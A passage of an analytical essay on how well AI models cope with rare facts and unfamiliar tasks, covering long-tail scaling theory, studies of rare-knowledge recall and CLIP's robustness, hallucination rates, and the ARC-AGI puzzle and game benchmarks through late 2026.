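That chance depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. Suppose the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive number. The smaller a is, the more of the total belongs to rare items. Among n examples, item k turns up about n × k^−(1+a) times, leaving out a constant factor. A learner that needs to see each item some fixed number of times will then have learned the items up to about number K, where

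K ∝ n^(1/(1+a))

The items after K together make up a share of all cases proportional to K^−a. Putting in the value of K gives

share of cases still unlearned ∝ n^(−a/(1+a))

If a is 1, a hundred times as much data cuts the error tenfold. For example, if item k has frequency 1/(k(k + 1)), the frequencies are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, and all the items after item K add up to 1/(K + 1). With 10,000 examples, the learner can expect to have seen roughly the first 100 items, and the rest make up about 1% of cases. With a million examples, it gets to about item 1,000, and the rest make up 0.1%. If the learner has to see each item ten times instead of once, the error is higher, at 3.1% and 0.32%, but it still falls tenfold.

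After the million examples, this learner has mastered only 1,000 items from an endless list. A critic can always name an item it will get wrong, as Marcus does with LLMs, but the learner is right 99.9% of the time.

The error falls slowly because so many items are rare. If there were only 1,000 items, all equally common, the error after 10,000 examples would be about 0.005%. In written language, by contrast, the kth most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. This pattern is called Zipf's law, and *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) calls it the oldest known quantitative law of language. With word frequencies like these, a is close to 0, so the formula predicts hardly any improvement from more data. Hutter counted the first 20,469 words of a book and found that more than half of the different words appeared only once.

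*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends similar reasoning from words to the facts and skills an LLM learns. It assumes that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, that the network learns each piece after enough examples of it, and that the frequencies of the pieces follow a power law. These assumptions give the same formula relating error to the amount of data. If every piece also takes up the same number of weights, the error falls with the size of the network as size^−a.

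They first tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks, with a = 0.4. In each task, the network had to tell whether the sum of three particular binary digits out of 100 was odd or even. It learned each task rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while its average error fell smoothly. A smooth average curve can therefore hide many abrupt gains on individual tasks.

For real LLMs, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes. The loss fell as model size grew, with an exponent of about 0.083, excluding the largest model, which did not fit the curve. If their theory is right, a is also about 0.083. The table shows what the formula implies for that value and two others.

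| Value of a | Error left after 100 times more data | Extra data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of the earlier error | 100 times |
| 0.4 | 27% | about 3,200 times |
| 0.083 | 70% | about 10 trillion times |

Nobody can collect ten trillion times as much text as developers already use. If the last row describes LLMs, training on more ordinary text will keep helping, but it will never come close to covering all the rare cases.

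There are reasons to doubt that the theory holds. Michaud and colleagues tried to check the frequencies more directly by sorting 10,000 of a small model's predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. Group sizes fell with an exponent of 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but does little to confirm it. If the exponent is really 1.24, a is 0.24 rather than 0.08, which would make the outlook a good deal better. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training.

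### When one lesson serves many items

The larger omission is shared structure, since Hutter's learner learns nothing about one item from another. A pupil who has learned to carry can add millions of pairs of numbers that no textbook contains. Although each sum is rare, every sum that requires carrying helps teach it. If much of the tail consists of rare combinations of common skills, a network can cover it with far less data than the formula requires. The networks that Redhardt and colleagues trained on combinations of mathematical modules did something like this.

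Hutter calls the memorising learner "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he thinks it captures a real reason why error falls as a power law. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that skills may build on one another, and that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than just one. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same exponent for data as a limiting case of a broader theory, in which a network learns many pieces gradually and in parallel. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes both earlier derivations as based on memorisation, and instead analyses data with a hierarchy of shared parts.

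*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested how much a real LLM behaves like a lookup table by comparing Pythia's predictions with counts of which token had followed the same text in the training data. The two matched almost perfectly for 20% of a sample that mixed short and long, common and rare pieces of text. The match generally improved with larger models and more training, but predictions and counts still differed a lot on a long tail of inputs. These differences aren't necessarily mistakes, because if a piece of text occurred only twice, a model should also draw on similar passages. Frequency didn't fully explain how well the two matched, since the models also had trouble matching the counts for some very common pieces of text that can continue in many ways.

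The formula is most plausible for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because learning one doesn't help a model predict another. The seen-once bound also applies to these facts. For skills, the formula's plausibility depends on how much the skills have in common, and nobody has measured that for written language as a whole.

Developers can change how often a type of problem appears in the training data. If it makes up a billionth of the web, they can make it a thousandth of the training data by repeating examples or generating new ones, but they first have to know that it is too rare.

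### Rare facts in the models of 2022

Some developers had released their training data by 2022, so researchers could count how often a fact appeared in it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) did this for thousands of quiz questions. For each question, it counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born.

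BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. The document counts were rough. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents and found that only a third contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% contained something useful.

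Questions about obscure things don't seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues gave people the relevant Wikipedia text and found that they did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which meant deleting about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell a lot on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents. This is much stronger evidence that the documents themselves affect accuracy than the correlation alone.

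The researchers then looked at questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Accuracy on these rose by a roughly constant amount each time model size was multiplied by a given factor. If that trend continued, a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights, over five million times as many as the largest one had, to match people or a strong specialised system. The extrapolation goes far beyond the models they measured, whose sizes spanned a factor of about 300, and assumes that nothing changes except size, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

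More data did not look promising either. Five times as much text would usually bring only small gains, and text from new sources would probably have the same gaps. The same facts tended to be rare in all five of the large collections compared, although different groups had put them together in different ways.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often people write about something. They made 14,000 questions about facts such as a person's birthplace or a film's director. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and GPT-3, the largest they tested, got 19%. On all the questions together, the 20-billion-weight model got 25% and GPT-3 got 35%, and most of GPT-3's gain came from questions about popular subjects. Even the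 low scores may slightly overstate what the models know, because a model can sometimes guess a person's nationality from the name.

Mallen and colleagues write that making models larger does not appreciably improve their memory for rare facts, whereas Kandpal and colleagues call it highly beneficial. Their results differ less than these descriptions suggest, because a gain that requires multiplying a model's size looks flat over a small range of sizes. The models they tested are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how much a 2026 model remembers. The dependence on frequency is more likely to have lasted, because it follows from how training works.

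### Uncommon things in pictures

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in models that connect pictures with words. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests, such as kinds of fish and brushing teeth, and counted how often each appeared in the training data. They then tested 34 models, 10 that match pictures to text and 24 that generate pictures.

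Each time the number of training examples of a concept grew tenfold, the models' performance on it rose by roughly the same amount. If accuracy rose from 30% to 40% between 100 and 1,000 examples, the next ten points would take 9,000 more examples and the ten after that would take another 90,000. The phrase "exponential data" in the paper's title refers to this pattern. The pattern persisted when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, so near-copies of the test pictures don't explain it. Models did much worse on a new test made up of rare concepts than on the usual tests.

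This comparison is between different concepts, and common things may also be easier to recognise, so it is weaker evidence that frequency affects accuracy than retraining a model without certain documents. Someone who wants a model to recognise a particular rare bird can find a thousand photographs of it with modest effort, but doing the same for every rare thing would take far more work. As with text, the same concepts were rare in all the collections, so gathering more pictures from the web would add mostly what the models already had.

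### Why CLIP could recognise sketches

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was for a while the best example of a network that could cope with unfamiliar inputs. It learned by matching 400 million pictures to their captions. Earlier image models, trained on ImageNet photographs, did badly on sketches and paintings of the same objects. CLIP did far better, but researchers disagreed about whether its training method had reduced the outlier problem or its training data contained so many sketches that they were not outliers for CLIP.

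Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, changed one factor at a time. They ruled out the captions, the training objective and the amount of data as the main causes of CLIP's robustness, which left the range of pictures in the training data. A wider range might teach a network features that carry over to new styles, or it might just mean that the training data already includes those styles.

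The next experiment supported the first explanation. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed every training picture that was more similar to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet was, about 8 million of 200 million pictures. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50% to 45%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to get about 14%.

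However, they had removed only the closest matches. As they pointed out, removing the closest matches to a test sketch of a dog could leave sketches of cats in the training data. Some of the same team then tried to remove the whole style. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), they labelled thousands of pictures by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions", such as drawings, paintings and clip art. They found that at least 11 million renditions had survived the earlier removal. They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million pictures each. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

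| Training pictures | Tested on photographs | Tested on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the whole collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The proportion lost was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so adding more photographs did not close the gap. The researchers conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new styles.

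"Illusion" is too strong a word for the paper's results. The model scored 17.8%, whereas guessing would score below 1% because the tests have hundreds of categories. The paper also found that models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Much of what the models learned from photographs therefore carried over, but they needed some examples of the new style to use it.

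The two experiments are largely consistent. CLIP can recognise a sketched dog without having seen a similar sketch of a dog if it has seen sketches of other things, but it does much worse if it has seen no sketches. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled both the styles and the objects in the training data, and found that varied styles were essential to both domain and compositional generalisation. They also found that training on a poorly chosen subset of objects in a style could, surprisingly, leave a model worse at the remaining objects in that style than training on no examples of the style.

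This supports Marcus on one point, since much of the apparent success on outliers was success on familiar styles. It also supports advocates of scaling, because a large enough dataset turned a whole class of former outliers into ordinary cases without anyone planning it.

### Knowing less and guessing more

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, February 2026) describes persistent failures on rare knowledge and reports that scaling has mainly improved performance on common facts. It sorts rare knowledge into four kinds: little-used languages and dialects, cultures with little presence on the web, specialised fields, and events that are very recent or long past. In one study it cites, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt described the patient's signs.

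Badhe and colleagues trace these failures to every stage of building and running a model. A rare fact produces few updates to the weights in training, and updates from more common material can overwrite them. Tokenisers often split an unusual name into many fragments. Later training can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions. Finally, the software that chooses each token often discards the least likely candidates, which may include the right answer to an obscure question. In that case the model has retained the fact but does not produce it, so a wrong answer does not prove that the knowledge is missing.

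The survey came out before the strongest models of late 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes results for these models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In the firm's results from late October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

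These rates measure what a model does when it doesn't have the answer, not how often that happens. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate therefore doesn't mean that it gets most facts wrong. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

Suppose one model answers 700 out of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, or 177 questions. Another answers 400 correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest, or 24 questions. Artificial Analysis has an index that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. The first model would score higher on it, though a doctor or a lawyer might reasonably prefer the second because it gives far fewer wrong answers.

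Developers can change how often a model guesses without changing how much it knows. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. This fits Kalai and colleagues' claim that models guess largely because of how developers train and grade them. The differences between companies also support this claim, although the models were not all failing on the same questions, because the questions a model fails on become more obscure as it knows more.

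None of these figures measures whether models know more rare facts than they did in 2022. That would require accuracy scores for questions sorted by how rare the fact is, as in the older studies. The low rates do show that a current model can often recognise when it doesn't know a fact, and it can then look the fact up.

### What search can supply

For rare facts, letting a model look things up works much better than scaling it up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy no longer fell as facts became rarer, and was highest on the rarest. A search program that had to find the paragraphs itself also helped most with rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found that a model with 2.7 billion weights and one retrieved paragraph beat GPT-3 without retrieval on their 4,000 least popular questions.

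Retrieved paragraphs corrected GPT-3's answers on 17% of all the questions, but they also made right answers wrong on 10%, mostly because the search returned bad results. The paragraph contained the right answer in only 14% of the cases where retrieval made the answer wrong, compared with 88% of the cases where it helped. Mallen and colleagues got their best results by searching only when the subject was unpopular enough that the model probably didn't remember it.

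Those systems used a single paragraph from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A model that can search several times and compare the results should avoid many of the same mistakes, but search only helps if someone has written the fact down where the model can find it. The model also has to recognize when to search, and it may not look up a date if it is already confident in the wrong one.

A model that can search doesn't need to have seen a fact many times in training. One page containing the fact is enough, even if that page wasn't in the training data. People look things up all the time, and if AGI is allowed to do the same, failures on rare facts are much weaker evidence that AGI is far off.

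Search helps less with rare skills, because a model that finds a description of an unusual method still has to carry it out. In Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment, models did no better when the prompt included the method. The altered surgeon riddle contains all the facts needed to answer it, and a model that mistakes it for the original would probably not search anyway.

Worked examples come closer to giving a model a skill. They greatly improved GPT-4's addition in base 9, for instance, and a search program could in principle have found them. Retrieving examples works only if the model can pick up the method from a few of them and somebody has already published solutions to similar problems, so it can't help with a task that is new to everyone.

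## Puzzles and games made to be new to the model

A task that is new to everyone has no published solution for a model to remember or look up. François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, has been building tests from such tasks since 2019. A developer can make a system good at a known task by giving it enough practice examples or by programming in the solution. A chess program can beat the world champion and still be unable to play draughts. Chollet's tests therefore compare AI systems with people on unfamiliar tasks that require only basic knowledge.

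Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report on the third test in the series, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a model that could do every existing job would still not be AGI if it needed more practice than people do to learn a new one.

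### A grid puzzle

The original test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 cells on a side and use ten colours.

In one of the public puzzles, each example pairs a 3 × 3 grid, in which some cells are coloured and the rest are black, with a 9 × 9 grid. The large grid has a copy of the whole small grid in the position of each coloured cell, and the rest is black. A solver might guess instead that each coloured cell is enlarged into a solid 3 × 3 block, but the blocks in the examples have gaps. If a new grid has coloured cells only in its four corners, the answer has four copies of that pattern in its own corners, or 16 coloured cells in all.

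To do this, a solver needs to recognise shapes and copies but doesn't need any facts about the world. The designers drew only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, and that some things move with a purpose. They gave each puzzle a different rule and kept the official test puzzles hidden, so a model could not simply have memorised the answers.

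The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs did worse, rising from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. At the end of 2024, an early version of o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Most of the improvement came within months from training models to reason, after four years of scaling had barely helped.

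ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules, and people take about 300 seconds to solve each one, up from 30 in the first version. By December 2025, the best commercial model had scored 37.6%, and the best system that repeatedly revised its own answers had scored 54% (ARC Prize, 2025).

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours, and on each move the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. ARC Prize tells the model in its prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves or what the keys do.

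One of the public games, ar25, has a blue shape and an orange one. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how two versions of Anthropic's Claude played the game's first level. By the fifth screen, Opus 4.8 had noted that blue moved three cells left whenever orange moved three cells right, and concluded that the two were mirror images about column 31. If blue is in column 20, for example, orange is in column 42, and after the move they are in columns 17 and 45. This rule lets a player predict what a move will do. Opus 4.8 finished the level in 24 actions, while the slightly older Opus 4.7 took 136 and never stated the rule.

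The first level of each game is a sort of tutorial, which even random play occasionally completes. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. Opus 4.8 did well on some early levels but then committed to a wrong sub-goal, and its overall score was only 1.5%.

The foundation hired game developers to make the games by hand and avoid resemblances to existing ones. It also checked the games for novelty. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. This check is lenient. If each game needs a 400-line program and the two programs have 300 lines in common, a joint program takes 500 lines, which is 37.5% shorter than 800, so the games pass. When the programs are equally long, the check catches little except near-duplicates, so the variety of the games depends mostly on the designers'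 judgement.

The hidden games are a stronger safeguard. ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for an annual contest. The hidden games are harder, and many of their mechanics do not appear in the public ones. The designers tried to make each hidden game new in kind, not only in structure.

### Scoring by moves

A program can finish many games by trying everything. The winner of a 2025 preview contest used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and explored as much as possible in the hope of finding a solution. ARC Prize therefore scores players by how few moves they need.

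The score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so the last level of a five-level game counts for a third of the total. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but a model can't use it to make up for levels it didn't finish.

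Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a model completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 11.25%

although it finished three levels out of five. A model that completed every level of every game, but took five times as many actions as the baseline, would score 4%. A very low score is therefore compatible with some understanding of the games, and part of the later rise came from models wasting fewer moves.

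ARC Prize paid ten members of the public to try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. This is what it means when it reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. The baseline for each level comes from a middling performer among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores 50% may therefore be about as good as a typical person, rather than half as good.

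The score counts only actions, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before each one without lowering its score. The foundation admits that reducing time, computation and data to a single count of actions is an "opinionated decision", and it makes a large difference to what the results mean. GPT-6 Astra learned the games from very little experience, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet cares most about, but its cheapest good run on the hidden games cost $17,332, or about $315 a game, compared with roughly $20 a game for the human testers.

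### From 0.5% to 81% in eight months

The table shows how the best scores rose on ARC Prize's own standard set-up. All of them are for hidden games.

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

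In the spring, ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* names one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly noticed what an action did to the screen but misunderstood how the game worked. Models also dropped correct hypotheses or got stuck on wrong ones. In one game, Opus 4.7 made 295 moves and restarted 17 times without identifying which object it controlled.

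These look like the failures on outliers that Marcus describes, and at the time they were good evidence for his view. The best system had already solved more than half of ARC-AGI-2, so skill at one unfamiliar format had not carried over to the next. By September the evidence had changed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves, and it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

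The foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

Contest entries have to run without the internet on modest hardware, so these results don't depend on the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model from the Qwen family, compressed to fit the contest's machines. The entry scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. The agent tried short runs of moves to test its ideas about the rules, and kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. It had no training on the test games,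 so it learned each one entirely through these files.

### How much credit the harness deserves

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the foundation decided not to use any elaborate harness for official scores, because it wanted to measure the model rather than the skill of whoever wrote the software around it. Its own experiments had shown how much a harness could change a score. Researchers at Duke University had built one that let a model search its record of the game by writing code. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, which the Duke team had not seen while building the harness, Opus 4.6 scored 0% either way.

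OpenAI objected in July that the plain set-up was distorting the results. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only a record of the moves with brief notes, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. That limit leaves room for about 42 screens, at one character for each of a screen's 4,096 cells, so after a few dozen moves the record no longer included the start of the game.

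OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. Headlines such as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* then compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Opus 5 had just scored. That comparison is unsound because Opus 5 was scored on the hidden games. With the official harness, Sol had scored only 7.8% on the hidden games, compared with 13.3% on the public ones.

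Chollet largely accepted the objection. He told critics that developers could not use a harness that was made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but could use general settings available to every customer if they reported those settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes scores for two set-ups. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the "provider adapter" lets it keep its internal reasoning and condense long histories.

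| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the figures for the newer models come from Faisal. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't list the harness, but it is presumably the adapter score.

The harness alone is unlikely to explain Astra's scores, despite the gap between the columns. On the standard harness, changing the model from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the score on hidden games from 7.8% to 62.7%. With its reasoning preserved, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones. General tools had not been enough for earlier models either. In May, the foundation adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program that has memory and can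 run code, and it scored 5.2% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

Raising Astra's effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 98.4% to 98.6% with the adapter. Without the adapter, the model may have spent much of the extra thinking reconstructing what it had already worked out and then lost.

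The standard harness treats every model alike, which helps when comparing companies. The adapter score seems a better guide to whether a model can cope with something unfamiliar, because the adapter contains no hints about the games and the human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier.

Models can score much higher with harnesses written for these games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan moves. Claude models scored 99% this way in July, when the best official score was still far lower. But they played only the public games, and whenever the first model scored below 80 on a game, the team ran a stronger one and kept the better result. To show that a high score on the public games can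 mean little, ARC Prize built its own harness using human solutions to those games, and it scored 95.3%.

### Whether the tests stayed new

Keeping the answers secret stops a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it for the format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 contest, raised the concern that knowledge of the kind of test was letting models overfit to it. The later *ARC-AGI-3* report explains how this could happen. A developer could have a model invent new grid puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the model would have practised on puzzles similar to almost any that the hidden set could contain.

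The foundation had found a sign of this while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Puzzle files store colours as digits, and the prompt contained neither the name ARC nor a key to the colours. But Gemini wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the code ARC uses. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. This doesn't prove that the exposure accounts for its score, and Gemini still had to solve the puzzles.

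Two results from late 2026 make the worry about ARC-AGI-2 more serious. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, beating the 2025 winner. A network so small can hardly be a general reasoner, so specialised practice must help a lot on these puzzles. The second result is in ARC Prize's table, where Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 78.1% and 5.81% a few weeks before. Harsher scoring of ARC-AGI-3's games explains part of the difference between the two tests, but a high score on the grid puzzles still clearly doesn't imply that a model can handle unfamiliar tasks in general.

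The same thing may have happened with the games. The foundation tried to prevent it by publishing few of them and making the hidden ones different. But it warned at the outset that developers could train on large numbers of similar games, and Astra came out more than five months after the launch, which is long enough to generate many of them. We can't tell from a score on the hidden games whether a developer did this.

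If OpenAI did train Astra on invented games, its score would be less impressive as a first encounter with a new kind of task. The score would still have some value, because the hidden games differ from one another in their rules and goals, and Astra had to discover these in each game by playing, usually in fewer moves than a person. Lake and Baroni's network raised the same issue, since it had practiced learning miniature grammars. Many of the human testers will also have played other video games. Training on invented games would, however, leave it uncertain how well Astra's ability carries over to tasks that aren't turn-based games on a grid.

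A little evidence on that comes from outside the test. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the first Slay the Spire had been popular for years, so the sequel was hardly a new kind of game.

The results fit the foundation's own theory poorly by comparison. In April it wrote that reasoning models could automate a field only if the underlying model had enough knowledge of the field and the field gave exact feedback on whether an answer was correct. Human reasoning, by contrast, "is *not* bound by domain knowledge", it wrote. It had designed the hidden games so that knowledge of earlier games would help little, and the only feedback they give on success is that a level ends. If the theory were right, models should have kept failing at these games.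 Keeping the theory after September requires assuming that developers supplied the missing knowledge through lookalike games, and that this covered nearly all the hidden games.

### Rules in the model's own shorthand

ARC Prize reports that, while playing, Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state of the game and plan its moves. In July, Opus 5 had similarly translated the games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, according to the ARC Prize team in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

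The mirror game shows why that would help. "Blue moved left and orange moved right" describes one move, while the equation b + r = 62, where b and r are the columns of the two shapes, describes every position they can be in, including positions the player has never seen. A player that writes this down can work out where orange will end up without trying the move, which saves actions. Marcus's copying network, trained on even numbers, failed to learn this sort of rule, which holds for any value, whether or not it appeared in the examples.

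So a network can now form general rules about an unfamiliar system and use them, at least in these games. Nobody built the rules or the notation into it, although such notation is symbolic in Marcus's sense. It is less certain that the written rules caused the good play. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with letter puzzles, small models sometimes wrote correct working and then gave a wrong answer, or wrote incorrect working and then gave a right one. The ideal test would be to scramble Astra's notes halfway through a game and see whether it played worse.

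OpenAI's experiment with the two settings comes fairly close to that. When the harness deleted Sol's plans and insights after each move, Sol scored about a third of what it scored when it could keep them. The experiment changed two things at once and used an older model, but it suggests that what these models write while playing affects how well they play.

### Seeing, and inventing

ARC-AGI-3 is a visual test for people, but models receive each screen as text, with a symbol for the colour of each cell. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that a model can interpret pictures. Other tests in 2026 showed a wide gap between people and models in visual ability. On ActiveVision, a test from July, the best model scored 10.6% and people scored 96.1%.

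That gap is larger than most of those in the altered word problems, and nearly everyone can do these tasks. The result dates from the month in which the record on ARC-AGI-3 went from 7.8% to 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 came later, so the score is good evidence of a weakness in the models of mid-2026 but weak evidence about those of December.

The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas as well as the application of known ones. Scores from the first few days will be the most informative, because developers will not have had time to practise. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the leading models scored half a per cent or less. If the leading models of 2027 start much higher on ARC-AGI-4, that will be better evidence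 of a general ability to learn new tasks than the 100% that GPT-6.2 Astra reached on ARC-AGI-3 eight months after that test's release.

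## Open mathematical problems as a test of novelty

A developer can train a model on millions of generated lookalike games, but not on the solution to a problem that no one has solved. A model that proves an open conjecture therefore can't be repeating a proof from its training data. It may still be using techniques from that data, as human mathematicians do, so the proof alone doesn't establish how new its ideas are. Such a proof also doesn't establish whether the model can cope with unfamiliar cases outside mathematics, which is the question that matters most for Marcus's argument.

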